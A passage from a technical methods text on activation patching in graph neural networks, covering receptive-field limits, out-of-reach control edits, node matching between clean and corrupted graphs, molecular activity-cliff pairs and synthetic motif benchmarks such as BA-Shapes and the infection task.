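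*Reachability is not enough* (Bianchi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about placement. Bianchi trained networks to copy one of five labels from a marked source node to a marked query node on a path, with three marked distractors carrying other labels. The source and query were 2 to 10 steps apart during training, and the message-passing networks could carry information up to 20 steps.

| Network | Accuracy beyond the trained distances |
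|---|---|
| GatedGCN, AMP, MP-SSM, A-DGN | About 20% (chance) at distance 15 |
| Stable-ChebNet | 95% at distance 20, 20% at distance 21 |
| GraphGPS, GRIT (graph transformers) | 100% up to distance 40 |

All of these networks scored at least 99.6% at the trained distances. Stable-ChebNet fails exactly where its reach ends, as the derivation predicts. The four networks in the first row fail well inside their reach, and when Bianchi changed the source's label, their predictions no longer reliably changed to match. Moving the query back to within 10 steps of the source made the predictions correct again. Since the failures appeared only at distances absent from training, they may reflect poor generalisation more than compression. Whatever the cause, an edit 15 steps from the target would have produced a useless pair for these networks. A pair should therefore use distances that occur in the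 training data, even if the number of layers allows longer ones.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much over-squashing matters in practice. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers worry about it too much, and found that methods that reduce it don't consistently improve accuracy. This may be because many benchmark labels depend mainly on nearby nodes. Bianchi's test on molecules suggests that distant nodes do matter for some tasks. Bianchi matched atoms in different molecules whose surroundings were identical up to 2, 3 or 4 bonds away, and tested whether models could tell which atom had the larger charge. The graph transformer GRIT was right 69% of the time when given the whole molecules and 50% when given only the matched surroundings.

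The dispute about accuracy matters less for patching. Recovery divides by the gap between the two graphs' outputs, so a weak influence is a problem even if the network's predictions are excellent. Before building pairs, an experimenter can measure how much nodes at each distance influence the target in the trained network. Bianchi does this with gradients for continuous features and by substituting another permitted value for discrete ones. The "realized range" is the smallest radius that contains, say, 90% of the total influence. For node 0 in the path network, it is 2, one step less than the reach.

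A sensible procedure is to start with edits at distance L − 1 and check the gap. If the gap is too small to distinguish from rounding errors, as it often will be in networks with many layers, the experimenter can move the edit closer. The edit will then act in more layers, and the experimenter can use the formula L − d to decide at which layers full recovery is possible.

### Edits out of reach as controls

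An edit that can't reach the target is useless for tracing a property, but it makes a good control because the output has to stay the same, even when any node is patched. To be out of reach, a feature change must be at least L + 1 steps from the target. An edge flip needs its nearer endpoint at least L steps away, or L + 1 in a graph convolutional network. In the path example, deleting 3–4 leaves node 0's output at 13 in the network that only adds values. In a graph convolutional network with all weights set to 1 and no nonlinearity, the same deletion changes the output from 0.880 to 0.890, because node 3's message to node 2 becomes stronger.

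Bianchi's molecule test includes a control of this kind on a trained network. For a three-layer GatedGCN, surroundings of three or four bonds contain everything that can affect the prediction. Cutting away the rest of the molecule left the predictions unchanged, as expected. A graph convolutional network would need one more bond of context to guarantee this, because the cut changes the degrees of the outermost atoms.

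*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a language-model study, uses a simpler check, in which running the patching code without patching anything must reproduce the original probability exactly. An edit outside the target node's receptive field tests more, because the code overwrites values near the edit with different ones. Such an edit also works on ordinary graphs with ordinary node features, unlike pairs that the 1-WL test can't separate. The graph only has to extend far enough beyond the receptive field.

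A nonzero effect points to a mistake or to a hidden connection between distant nodes. Possible connections include positional encodings recomputed after the edit, a normalisation step that averages over all nodes, and edge features computed from the whole graph. A mistake in the node correspondence can also produce a nonzero effect, for example if the code copies node 4's value into node 1.

Combining edits requires care because one edit can bring another within the target's reach. Adding an edge between nodes 0 and 4, for example, brings node 4's features within one step of the target, so a feature change that was out of reach in the clean graph may be within reach in the corrupted one. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023), which proves that certain changes can't alter a prediction, handles this by taking the union of the receptive fields over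 all the graphs that its edits could produce. For a patching pair, that means the union over the clean and corrupted graphs.

### Global pooling, virtual nodes and graph transformers

All of this assumes that the output belongs to one node and that information travels only along edges. If the network pools all final vectors into one output, every node is a target. Every edit is then within reach, a flipped edge acts in every layer, and any changed site can affect the output. In the path network with edge 2–3 deleted, the number of useful sites rises from 3 to 11. The pooled sum is 95 for the clean graph and 57 for the corrupted one. Restoring all nodes gives a recovery of 0.24 after layer 1 and 0.55 after layer 2, whereas both values were 1 when node 0 was the only target. It can therefore help to record how much each node's final vector contributes to the pooled output, and to trace the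 nodes with the largest changes separately.

A virtual node is an extra node connected to all the others, which many networks use as a shortcut. In the version that Mishayev and colleagues tested, the network updates the virtual node after each layer and adds its vector to every other node. An edge flip can then affect the whole graph by the end of the first layer. The virtual node can also be patched and has an obvious counterpart in the other run. Patching it shows how much of the effect passes through it. That share may be small, because the virtual node has to summarise the entire graph and sends the same vector to every other node. On the task with n sources and n targets, adding a virtual node brought only modest gains.

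For graph transformers, where to place the edit depends on where the graph enters the computation. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares several designs that differ in this respect.

| Design | Effect of an edge flip |
|---|---|
| Attention only between neighbours | Acts in every layer, with the same reach as message passing |
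| Attention between all nodes, adjusted for distance in the graph | Acts in every layer, between all pairs whose distance changes |
| Attention between all nodes, with no use of the edges | None |

In the second design, deleting edge 2–3 from the path changes the distance between six of the ten pairs of nodes, and it can affect all six pairs directly in the first layer. The third design depends on edges only if the input features encode them, for example through positional encodings. Flipping an edge then changes only the input features, so restoring all nodes at any layer restores the output, as in a language model.

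Distance in the graph is also a poor guide to which sites matter in networks where every node can attend to every other. When El and colleagues trained such networks, the learned attention tended not to follow the edges of the input graph, and a few nodes strongly influenced predictions regardless of distance. An experimenter who patches a network like this has to test all nodes, not only those near the edit or the target.

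## Deciding which node corresponds to which

An experimenter who makes the corrupted graph by editing a copy of the clean one starts with the node correspondence but can easily lose it, because graph software often renumbers the remaining nodes after a deletion. For example, removing node 1 from a graph stored as 0 to 4 moves nodes 2, 3 and 4 into rows 1, 2 and 3. To preserve the correspondence, the experimenter can give each node a permanent identifier that the network never receives, and save with each pair a list that assigns every corrupted row a clean row or "none".

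Other pairs come with only part of the map, or none of it.

| Origin of the pair | Nodes with a known match | Nodes without one |
|---|---|---|
| Edge flip, double edge swap or feature swap | All | None |
| Added or deleted nodes | All others | The added or deleted nodes |
| Replaced subgraph | Nodes outside the subgraph | Nodes in both versions of the subgraph |
| Corrupted graph from a generative model | Usually none | Usually all |
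| Two graphs found in a dataset | None, unless the data include shared identifiers | All |

### Graph matching

Graph matching fills in the missing part of the map. Let A and B be the adjacency matrices of the clean and corrupted graphs, and suppose for now that both have n nodes. The clean nodes have features x_i and the corrupted nodes have features y_j. A permutation matrix P has P_ij = 1 if clean node i goes with corrupted node j. The task is to find the P that minimises

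‖A − P B Pᵀ‖² + λ · Σ over i, j of P_ij ‖x_i − y_j‖²

The first term adds up the squared differences between matching entries of the two matrices. An edge present in only one graph adds 2 to this sum, because each undirected edge appears twice in its matrix. The second term penalises matches between nodes with different features, and λ sets its weight.

In the three-layer path network from the previous section, deleting the edge 2–3 lowers the output at the target, node 0, from 13 to 12. Suppose someone saved both graphs but lost the map between their nodes. For the matching only, we give the target node the feature 1 and all other nodes the feature 0, and set λ to 1.

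| Clean nodes matched with corrupted nodes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Edge cost | Feature cost | R, node 0 after layer 1 | R, node 2 after layer 1 | R, node 1 after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 (true map) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The true map has a cost of 2 because of the deleted edge. The second map has a cost of 6 because it gets three edges wrong. It sends the corrupted edge 0–1 to clean nodes 0 and 2, which have no edge between them, and it leaves the clean edges 0–1 and 2–3 without a counterpart. The feature term also matters because, without the marker on the target node, eight of the 120 possible maps tie at a cost of 2, including the last two in the table.

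Matching nodes is hard because the cost of matching each node depends on how its neighbours are matched, so the nodes can't be matched independently. Riesen, Fischer and Bunke (2016), in *Approximation of Graph Edit Distance by Means of a Utility Matrix*, identify the task as a quadratic assignment problem, which is NP-hard.

### Four ways to find a map

The most reliable option is to compute the exact graph edit distance and keep the node map that achieves it. According to *A Separator-based Algorithm for the Graph Edit Distance Problem* (2026), finding the minimum-cost sequence of edits is equivalent to finding the minimum-cost node map if the edit costs satisfy the rules of a metric, such as the triangle inequality. The paper's exact algorithm can also return the map.

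Graph size is the main limit on computing exact edit distances. *GEDAN* (2025) kept only graphs with at most 9, 16 and 10 nodes from three molecule datasets to keep exact distances feasible to compute. *Revisiting the Generalization of Neural Graph Edit Distance Models* (2026) supplies exact distances and node alignments for pairs from 11 collections, with graphs of up to 71 nodes. In the timings of *Computing Approximate Graph Edit Distance via Optimal Transport* (2024), exact methods slowed down sharply as either the graphs or the distance between them grew. Minimal pairs have small distances by design, which makes them easier for exact methods. In the same tests, exact methods scaled worse on dense graphs without node labels than on molecules, so informative features make the node alignment easier to find and less ambiguous.

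*Approximate graph edit distance computation by means of bipartite graph matching* (Riesen and Bunke, 2009) introduced a much faster approximation. It gives every possible match a penalty based on the two nodes and the edges directly attached to them, then finds the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total penalty, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. If the graphs have n and m nodes, the method adds m empty nodes to the first and n to the second, and a match with an empty node represents a deletion or an insertion. In the 2016 tests by Riesen and colleagues, the method averaged 4 to 34 milliseconds per pair, depending on the dataset.

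The approximation is fast because it doesn't check whether neighbours are matched to neighbours. On the path without the marker, it can compare only degrees, and 72 of the 120 maps tie for best, including the second map in the table. Even if the cost of the resulting map is close to the true distance, individual matches can be wrong. Riesen, Fischer and Bunke (2014), in *Combining Bipartite Graph Matching and Beam Search for Graph Edit Distance Approximation*, use the assignment as the starting point for a beam search, which keeps several promising alternatives at each step. This made the assignments substantially more accurate, while the run time stayed low.

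Fused Gromov-Wasserstein matching drops the requirement that each node has a single partner. Vayer, Chapel and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Transport for structured data with application on graphs*, treat a graph as a quantity of mass spread over its nodes and look for the cheapest way to move one graph's mass onto the other's. In a common form, the method minimises

Σ over i, j, k, l of [ (1 − α) d(x_i, y_j) + α |C(i,k) − C′(j,l)| ] T_ij T_kl

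Here T_ij is the mass that clean node i sends to corrupted node j, d compares features, C and C′ hold the distances between nodes within each graph, and α sets the balance between features and structure. *A contribution to Optimal Transport on incomparable spaces* (2020) describes T as a probabilistic matching of the nodes. The graphs may have different sizes, but every node must send or receive its full share, even if it has no real counterpart. Partial versions relax this requirement, and *Fused Partial Gromov-Wasserstein for Structured Objects* (2025) found that partial matching made graph classification and clustering more robust to outlier nodes.

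A maximum common subgraph matches only the part that the two graphs share. The search in *Fast Maximum Common Subgraph Search* (2025) builds one-to-one node pairs and abandons any branch that can't beat the largest common subgraph so far. The usual "induced" version requires any two matched nodes to be joined by an edge in both graphs or in neither, so it can never match both ends of a deleted edge with their true counterparts. On the path, it matches at most four nodes, and it may leave out node 2, the only useful patching site after layer 1. Maximising the number of shared edges instead avoids this, because all five nodes can then keep their partners.

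### When several maps fit equally well

The third map in the table reverses the path, but all its recoveries match the true map's. The clean path is symmetric, so nodes 0 and 4 have the same 1-WL colour in every round and therefore the same vector after every layer. The same is true of nodes 1 and 3, so either node of each pair can supply the patch.

Two nodes can be interchangeable at one layer and not at the next. After layer 1, clean nodes 1, 2 and 3 all hold the value 3, so swapping nodes 1 and 2, as the second map does, doesn't change the patched values. After layer 2 they hold 8, 9 and 8, so the swap patches corrupted node 1 with 9 instead of 8. This raises the output to 14, a recovery of 2 instead of 1.

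The fourth map has the same edge cost as the true one, but it gives wrong results from the first layer. It reverses only the piece 0–1–2, which is symmetric in the corrupted graph but not in the clean one. Corrupted node 2 receives clean node 0's value of 2, which it already has, so the one useful site after layer 1 appears to have no effect. Corrupted node 0 receives 3, and its recovery rises from 0 to 2. A tie in matching cost is therefore safe only if the tied clean nodes share a colour at the patched layer.

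This mistake would matter less with a pooled output than with a node-level target, which breaks the symmetry. Under pooling, the two ends of the symmetric piece contribute in the same way, so listing each result under the clean node that supplied the value gives the same list for both maps.

### Circular matching

When the inputs don't settle the map, matching each corrupted node with the clean node whose hidden vector is most similar can remove the difference that the experiment is supposed to trace. For example, the corrupted nodes here have the values 2, 3, 2, 2 and 2 after layer 1. The clean graph contains both 2s and 3s, so each corrupted node is matched to a clean node with an identical vector. All five patches then change nothing and give a recovery of 0, although the two outputs differ and the true map gives a recovery of 1 at node 2.

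In a larger network the vectors rarely match exactly, but the bias is in the same direction. To a first approximation, a patch's effect is the change in the vector times the output's sensitivity to it, and this method selects the map that changes the vectors least.

Comparing noising with denoising is a common cross-check, but it can't be relied on to catch a wrong node map. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two methods differ by an interaction term, which measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. The paper also proves an upper bound on this term proportional to the distance between the component's clean and corrupted values. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two methods' orderings of attention heads was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether a word was singular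 or plural, but 0.51 on tasks with larger changes. Matching nodes by similarity artificially shrinks the distance between clean and corrupted values, so noising and denoising can agree even when the map is wrong.

Choosing the map with the highest recovery is circular in the opposite direction. In the path example, copying clean node 2's final value of 25 into the target gives a recovery of 13. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, provide evidence that optimised interventions exploit this kind of freedom. They added artificial pathways to four language models, checked that the pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and then trained interventions to make the models give the other answer. On a pronoun task, with pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of the successes depended mainly on the added pathways. Choosing a node map allows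 less freedom than training an intervention, but searching many maps can still find one that succeeds for the wrong reason.

The experimenter should therefore choose the map before running the network, using only information from the inputs, such as features, edges and each node's distance to the target. Some bias remains, because a description of a node's surroundings can reproduce what the network computes. For example, corrupted node 2 has lost an edge, so matching by degree pairs it with an end of the clean path, and the patch again does nothing. It helps more to fix anchors, such as the target node or a unique atom, and to score the map as a whole.

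Where ties remain, one can report results for all the maps within a margin of cost set in advance. Without the marker, the eight tied maps on the path give these recoveries:

| Site | Recovery over the eight maps |
|---|---|
| Node 1 after layer 2 | 1 in all eight |
| Node 2 after layer 1 | 1 in four, 0 in four |
| Node 0 after layer 1 | 0 in four, 2 in four |

Only the first result is independent of the map. Larger graphs have too many possible maps to list, but a beam search can find a sample of good ones. The experimenter can also test the matching method on edited copies by hiding the true map, running the method, and comparing its matches and patching recoveries with those from the true map. Counting correct matches alone is too strict because it penalises swaps between clean nodes with equal vectors.

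### Unmatched nodes

Suppose the edit deletes nodes 3 and 4 from the path, and the output is now the sum over all nodes. The output falls from 95 to 41. Restoring the three remaining nodes after the last layer raises it only to 60, a recovery of 19/54 (0.35), because the other 35 units came from the deleted nodes. Restoring them after layer 2 gives a recovery of 0.20. These are the highest values one could expect from restoring every matched node at those layers, so a report should state them next to the single-node recoveries.

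The direction of the patch also matters. Every receiving node has a counterpart when clean values are copied into the smaller graph, but two nodes have none when corrupted values are copied into the larger graph. It's best to leave such nodes unpatched and report how many there are. Filling them with zeros or an average would add a second intervention, whose effect would be hard to separate from the patch's.

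### Soft matches

An easy way to handle uncertain matches is to use a transport plan to patch each corrupted node with a weighted average of its possible partners, but the result can mislead. On the path, patching node 2 after layer 1 restores everything or nothing, depending on which of the eight tied maps is used. Averaging over the maps gives the node a value of 2.5 and a recovery of 0.5, which makes the site look as if it carries half the information. The value 2.5 is also impossible in a normal run, since each node holds its degree plus one after one layer.

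In a nonlinear network, an average of vectors can lose a property that all of them share. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* includes a small circuit that assigns a vector to class A if its score is positive. Two vectors represent class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) with a score of 0.25 and (0, 1, 1, 0) with a score of 0.5. Their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), scores exactly 0, so the circuit doesn't assign it to class A. One of the paper's proposed safeguards is to project a patched vector onto the region spanned by averages of natural vectors from its class, but this average already lies in that region, so the projection would leave it unchanged. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) makes the same point with the example that averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" doesn't produce "mediocre".

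Averaging also makes the patch smaller. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared replacing an activation in an image network with the mean and with an activation from another image. Using another image's activation makes a change about √2 times larger, and after statistical correction it did more damage in seven of 12 blocks and less in none. If the possible partners vary independently around a common mean, an average of four changes the vector by about a fifth less than a single partner would. A weak effect from a soft match may therefore reflect only the smaller change.

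Checking whether patched vectors look normal is sensible but not enough. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags a patched value that lies more than two standard deviations from the usual distribution, and treats it as suspect if its effect is at least 10% of the original gap. Liu and Chen tested how well distance measures identify successful patches that depend on their added pathways. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural vector scored 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, so these misleading patches tended to look more normal than the genuine ones.

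Liu and Chen had more success with a test on later neurons. They restricted these neurons to the range seen in normal runs with the same answer and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the added pathway pushed single neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons, so the problem may be rare for ordinary patches. Graph networks could behave differently, especially with averaged vectors.

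A better use of a transport plan is to sample one-to-one maps from it, with likelier matches sampled more often, and report how much recovery varies across them. Each patch then copies a vector that the network actually computed. The vector may still not fit with its new neighbours, and copying only some of its neurons can create an unnatural mixture of the old and new vectors.

### Patching without a node map

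If the output belongs to one node, that target node always has a counterpart in the other graph. Patching only the target's vector, one layer at a time, shows at which layer the information reaches it, but not which path the information took through the graph.

For a graph-level output, the pooled vector has the same format in both runs, whatever the number of nodes. Replacing all of it is as uninformative as patching every node after the last layer. Replacing one neuron at a time shows which neurons carry the difference, though not which nodes.

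A compromise is to match groups, such as all oxygen atoms or all nodes three steps from the target. One can then add the difference between the clean and corrupted group averages to every node in the group, but this is risky. In the small circuit above, adding the difference between the class averages to one of the class-B vectors, (0, 0, 1, 0), turns it into class A, but only by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural vector of either class.

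Nodes can instead be matched by their roles in a causal model. In an example from *LLM Enhancers for GNNs*, a node's class is the most common class among its neighbours, and the experiment swaps the class of one neighbour between two graphs. It then searches the network for internal variables that have the same effect when swapped. The result still depends on which neighbour is matched. If the neighbours have classes A, B and B, replacing a B with A changes the majority, but replacing the existing A with A changes nothing. Because the search optimises for agreement with the causal model, the chosen variables need testing on graph pairs not used in the search.

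### Matched molecular pairs and activity cliffs

Matched molecular pairs from chemistry are real graph pairs for which most of the node correspondence is already known. The two molecules in a pair are identical except for one group at one position, so the atoms of the shared scaffold match one to one, and the replaced group is the edit. The most useful pairs for patching are activity cliffs, in which a small structural change causes a large change in potency.

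According to *GraphCliff* (2025), the benchmark MoleculeACE identifies pairs of molecules that are highly similar in their substructures, scaffold or SMILES strings (a way of writing molecules as text) but have inhibition constants that differ at least tenfold. The inhibition constant, Ki, is a concentration, and a lower value means stronger binding. In one pair, the test molecule has a Ki of 4.1 nanomolar and its partner in the training set has a Ki of 127 nanomolar. This is a 31-fold difference, or 1.49 on the base-10 logarithmic scale that the models predict. The molecules differ only in the linker, where a CH₂ group becomes C=O.

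If the graph stores hydrogens as a feature of the atom they belong to, this edit changes the carbon's hydrogen count from 2 to 0 and adds a double-bonded oxygen node. Only the oxygen is unmatched, so every atom in the CH₂ molecule can receive values copied from its counterpart in the C=O molecule. Symmetric positions, such as the two carbons next to the attachment point of a plain benzene ring, can swap counterparts without changing any result, as long as the network receives no 3D coordinates or other inputs that distinguish them.

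The two graphs differ more than the chemistry suggests, because the edit also changes the number of atoms, the number of bonds and one atom's degree. A good control would be the same CH₂-to-C=O replacement in molecules where the network predicts little change in potency. If patching a site shifts the prediction by the same amount in this pair and in the controls, the site probably responds to the extra oxygen in general rather than to whatever makes this pair an activity cliff.

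The measured cliff also doesn't guarantee a gap in the network's output. As *GraphCliff* explains, a single-site edit leaves most atoms' surroundings almost unchanged, so ordinary message passing can give the two molecules nearly identical vectors. If the two predictions differ by 0.05 instead of 1.49, the recovery is mostly noise, so the experimenter has to select pairs by the difference in predicted potency. It also helps if both molecules are outside the training set, because the network may have memorised the value of one it has seen.

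Some activity cliffs are not matched molecular pairs. Two SMILES strings can differ by only a few characters that open or close a ring, and string similarity does not show which atoms correspond. Such pairs need one of the matching methods above, and a chemist can often check the resulting map by eye.

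## Synthetic graphs with planted motifs

In a synthetic graph, the experimenter chooses the rule that sets the label, so patching results can be checked against a known answer. This check isn't possible when patching between two molecules, because nobody knows exactly which parts of a molecule determine its potency. A common way to build a synthetic graph is to attach a planted motif, a small subgraph that determines the label, to a random base graph. Most of these datasets come from research on explainers, which are methods for finding the part of a graph responsible for a prediction. They also suit patching, because the experimenter knows which nodes form the motif and can edit them without changing the rest of the graph.

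### Four datasets

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) describes BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, which were used to evaluate all four of the explainers it reviews. "BA" stands for Barabási–Albert, a type of random graph in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many edges.

| Dataset | Base graph | Motifs | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
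| BA-Shapes | One BA graph with 300 nodes | 80 houses | Per node: top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or outside |
| Tree-Cycles | A balanced binary tree with 8 levels | 80 six-node cycles | Per node: in a cycle or in the tree |
| BA-2Motifs | A new BA graph for every example | One house or one 5-cycle | Per graph: which motif it has |
| ShapeGGen, base version | 1,200 small subgraphs joined together | A house in each subgraph | Per node: one or two houses next to it |

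BA-Shapes has 300 + 80 × 5 = 700 nodes, and its generator then adds one random edge for every ten nodes. In the house from the earlier sections, r is the top, a and b are the shoulders, and c and d are the bottom nodes. The version of BA-2Motifs in the software library PyTorch Geometric has 1,000 graphs of 25 nodes each, half with a house and half with a 5-cycle.

ShapeGGen is a generator with adjustable settings, which Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*. It starts each subgraph from a motif and adds nodes one at a time, each with a single edge to an existing node. It then joins subgraphs with further edges, and rejects any edge that would put more than K motifs next to a node. The label of node v is

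y(v) = (number of motifs with at least one node in N(v)) − 1

In the base version, K is 2 and the graph has 13,150 nodes, of which 4,382 have one house next to them and 8,768 have two. Each node has 11 features, four of which correlate with the label, and the rest are mostly noise.

### Turning the graphs into pairs

The basic procedure is to edit only the edges inside the motif, leaving the base graph and the edge that attaches the motif unchanged. A house motif contains three cycles, and deleting a single edge can leave any one of them intact.

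| Deleted edge | Cycle that remains |
|---|---|
| a–b | The 5-cycle through all the nodes |
| a–r | The square a–b–d–c |
| c–d | The triangle a–b–r |

If the output changes after deleting a–r but not after deleting c–d, the network probably depends on the triangle more than on the square. Each edit removes one edge, so the edge count can't explain the difference, though the endpoints' degrees still might.

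The drawback is that BA-Shapes has no class for a damaged house, so the correct labels for its nodes are unclear. A double edge swap avoids this by replacing r–b and c–d with r–d and b–c, which produces another house with c as the top and r as a bottom node. Both graphs are valid examples, every degree stays the same, and the correct labels of r and c switch. If the motif attaches to the base graph at a shoulder, the attachment point keeps its role. In a network that sums neighbours' values and starts every node at 1, each node has the same value in both runs after the first layer. After the second, r's value falls by 1 because one of its neighbours now has degree 2 instead of 3. A network can therefore distinguish tops from bottoms by their neighbours' degrees, without detecting a triangle.

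The two classes of BA-2Motifs differ by one chord, a–b. Adding or removing this chord turns a valid example of one class into a valid example of the other, and each of the 25 nodes has a counterpart in the other graph. This is an unusually small edit for a pair in which both graphs resemble the training data, but it also changes the edge count. If every base graph is a tree with 20 nodes and 19 edges, and one edge attaches the motif, then every cycle graph has 25 edges and every house graph has 26, so a network could classify them all correctly by only counting edges.

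Adding an edge elsewhere to make up for the lost chord solves only part of this problem. The number of independent cycles in a graph is

|E| − |V| + (number of connected parts)

A house has two independent cycles and a 5-cycle has one. If an edit preserves the graph's node count, edge count and connectivity, it also preserves the total number of independent cycles, so the edge removed from the house must close a new cycle in the base graph. The edit is still a useful test, because a network that continues to predict "house" afterward is probably counting edges or cycles. The degree-preserving swap from the house to K(2,3) also keeps the edge count fixed, but K(2,3) belongs to neither class.

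For the same reason, no edit can remove a cycle from a Tree-Cycles graph while keeping the edge count the same and the graph connected. But the labels belong to nodes, so the edit only needs to move the cycle away from the target node. In a cycle through nodes 1 to 6, replacing edge 3–4 with 3–5 leaves a cycle through the other five nodes, with node 4 attached only to node 5.

In ShapeGGen, the simplest edit deletes the only edge between the target node and its second house. This changes the label from 1 to 0 and leaves both houses intact. But the generator draws the four informative features after setting the labels, so the target's features still match the old class. It's best to build two pairs, one that changes only the edge and one that changes only the informative features, shifting them to values typical of the other class. If the network's output differs only within the feature pair,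 patching the edge pair will reveal nothing about how the network counts houses.

### The rule for the label and the rule in the network

With a planted motif, the experimenter knows what determines the label, but not what a trained network uses to predict it. The main risk with planted motifs is confusing these two kinds of ground truth.

In Tree-Cycles, for example, a network could identify most cycle nodes by their degree alone. In the balanced binary tree, internal nodes have degree 3, leaves have degree 1 and the root has degree 2. If one edge attaches each six-node cycle to the tree, five of the cycle's nodes have degree 2. A network that labels every node of degree 2 as a cycle node would therefore make mistakes only at the attachment points, at the root and at leaves that carry a cycle. To test for this, the experimenter can take node 1 of a cycle as the target and delete edge 3–4.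 Node 1 is then no longer in a cycle, but its degree and those of its neighbours within the cycle are unchanged.

Himmelhuber and colleagues tested what a network needs to make predictions on BA-Shapes. They trained a three-layer graph convolutional network, gave it only part of the graph around a node, and measured the entropy of its prediction. Lower entropy means the network is more certain.

| Input | Top nodes | Shoulder nodes | Bottom nodes |
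|---|---|---|---|
| House motif | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Whole receptive field | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Target node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The house wasn't always the best explanation. For shoulder nodes, the whole receptive field gave slightly lower entropy, and for top nodes the house was barely better than the node alone. With natural logarithms, the highest possible entropy for four classes is 1.39, so the network's predictions for top nodes were quite uncertain whatever the input. For left shoulder nodes, Himmelhuber and colleagues also tried smaller parts of the house. The triangle and the square each gave the correct prediction in nearly all cases, with entropy similar to the full house's.

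They recommend a motif search, which tries several candidate subgraphs around the target and takes the one with the best entropy and accuracy as the ground truth for that network. This search shows which parts are sufficient on their own. For patching, the experimenter also needs to know which parts are necessary when the rest of the graph is present. The three single-edge deletions test this. If the triangle and the square are each sufficient, deleting a–r or c–d may change nothing, because only deleting a–b breaks both.

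According to Agarwal and colleagues' summary, *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) goes further and raises three problems. Several patterns may each be enough to produce the right label, and the network may have learned only one of them. A weak network may rely on something else. In some datasets, even a trivial baseline such as choosing random nodes or edges can find the planted motif.

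In *GraphFramEx*, Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) report that personalised PageRank gave the best explanations on the common synthetic benchmarks, which they call inadequate. Personalised PageRank ranks nodes by how often a random walk that keeps restarting at the target node visits them. It doesn't use the trained network, so matching the planted motif can't be good evidence about what the network computes.

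Agarwal and colleagues designed ShapeGGen to avoid the problems Faber and colleagues identified, but its informative features, which they count as part of the ground truth, still offer a second way to predict the label. On the base version, the best of eight explainers reached an average overlap of 0.32 with the true motif nodes, compared with 0.15 for random nodes and 1 for a perfect match. This could mean that the explainers are poor or that the network relies partly on something other than the house motifs. Patching avoids some of this ambiguity by measuring the network's response directly, but only if the graphs in a pair differ in something the network uses.

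### The infection task

The code for Faber and colleagues' paper has three tasks, called infection, community and saturation. The infection task is particularly well suited to patching because its label comes with a known path. He, Rafiey and colleagues used a version with random directed graphs of 1,000 nodes, with 50 infected nodes each. The network predicts the length of the shortest directed path from any infected node to the target. The six classes run from 0, for an infected target, to 5, for a distance of five or more. Their four-layer network made no mistakes on the test graph.

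To make a pair, we can move an infected flag by exchanging the features of an infected and a healthy node. All edges and the total number of infected nodes stay the same, and the node correspondence is trivial. Suppose the flag moves from s, the only nearest infected node, to s′, and the nearest of the other infected nodes is d₂ steps from the target t. The new label is

min( d(s′, t), d₂ )

with anything above 5 counted as 5. For example, let the graph contain the path s′ → s → m → t, with no shorter route from s′ and every other infected node at least four steps from t. With the flag at s, the label is 2. Moving it to s′ changes the label to 3.

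The limits derived earlier for patching sites also apply to this path. If s is k steps from t in an L-layer network, a node j steps along the path can matter after layer l only if

j ≤ l ≤ L − (k − j)

This assumes that nodes keep some of their own value from one layer to the next. With four layers and k = 2, each node has three possible layers.

| Node | Steps from s | Layers after which it can matter |
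|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| m | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| t | 2 | 2, 3, 4 |

Information from the flag at s′ travels along the same route one layer later. If k equals L, each node has only one possible layer, so the prediction is more precise.

Denoising and noising may give different results here. Denoising copies m's clean value after layer 1 into the corrupted run. That value encodes that m has an infected neighbour, so the prediction should move back towards 2. Noising copies m's corrupted value into the clean run, where s still has its flag and sends the same information to m again in layer 2. A weak noising effect at m therefore doesn't show that the path is wrong.

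The architecture can also affect how much recovery to expect. By default, Faber and colleagues' code passes each node's vectors from all four layers to the final classifier. Restoring the target's vector after layer 4 may therefore not give full recovery, because the classifier still receives corrupted vectors from the earlier layers.

He, Rafiey and colleagues provide some evidence that trained networks use the expected path. They scored every route through the layers by multiplying the gradients along it, and selected the highest-scoring one. To avoid ambiguity, they used only targets with a label below 5 and a single shortest path. Their method found exactly the true path for 99.07% of these targets. An earlier approximation that averages over the neurons at each node found it for 91.12% and took about the same time. In one example, the approximation left the true path because of an error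 in layer 3.

This is encouraging for patching, but gradients measure only the response to very small changes, and the result comes from one architecture and one test graph. Moving the flag and patching along the path would test whether the same nodes matter when the answer changes. If a patch off the path has a large effect, the experimenter should first look for a second route of the same length.

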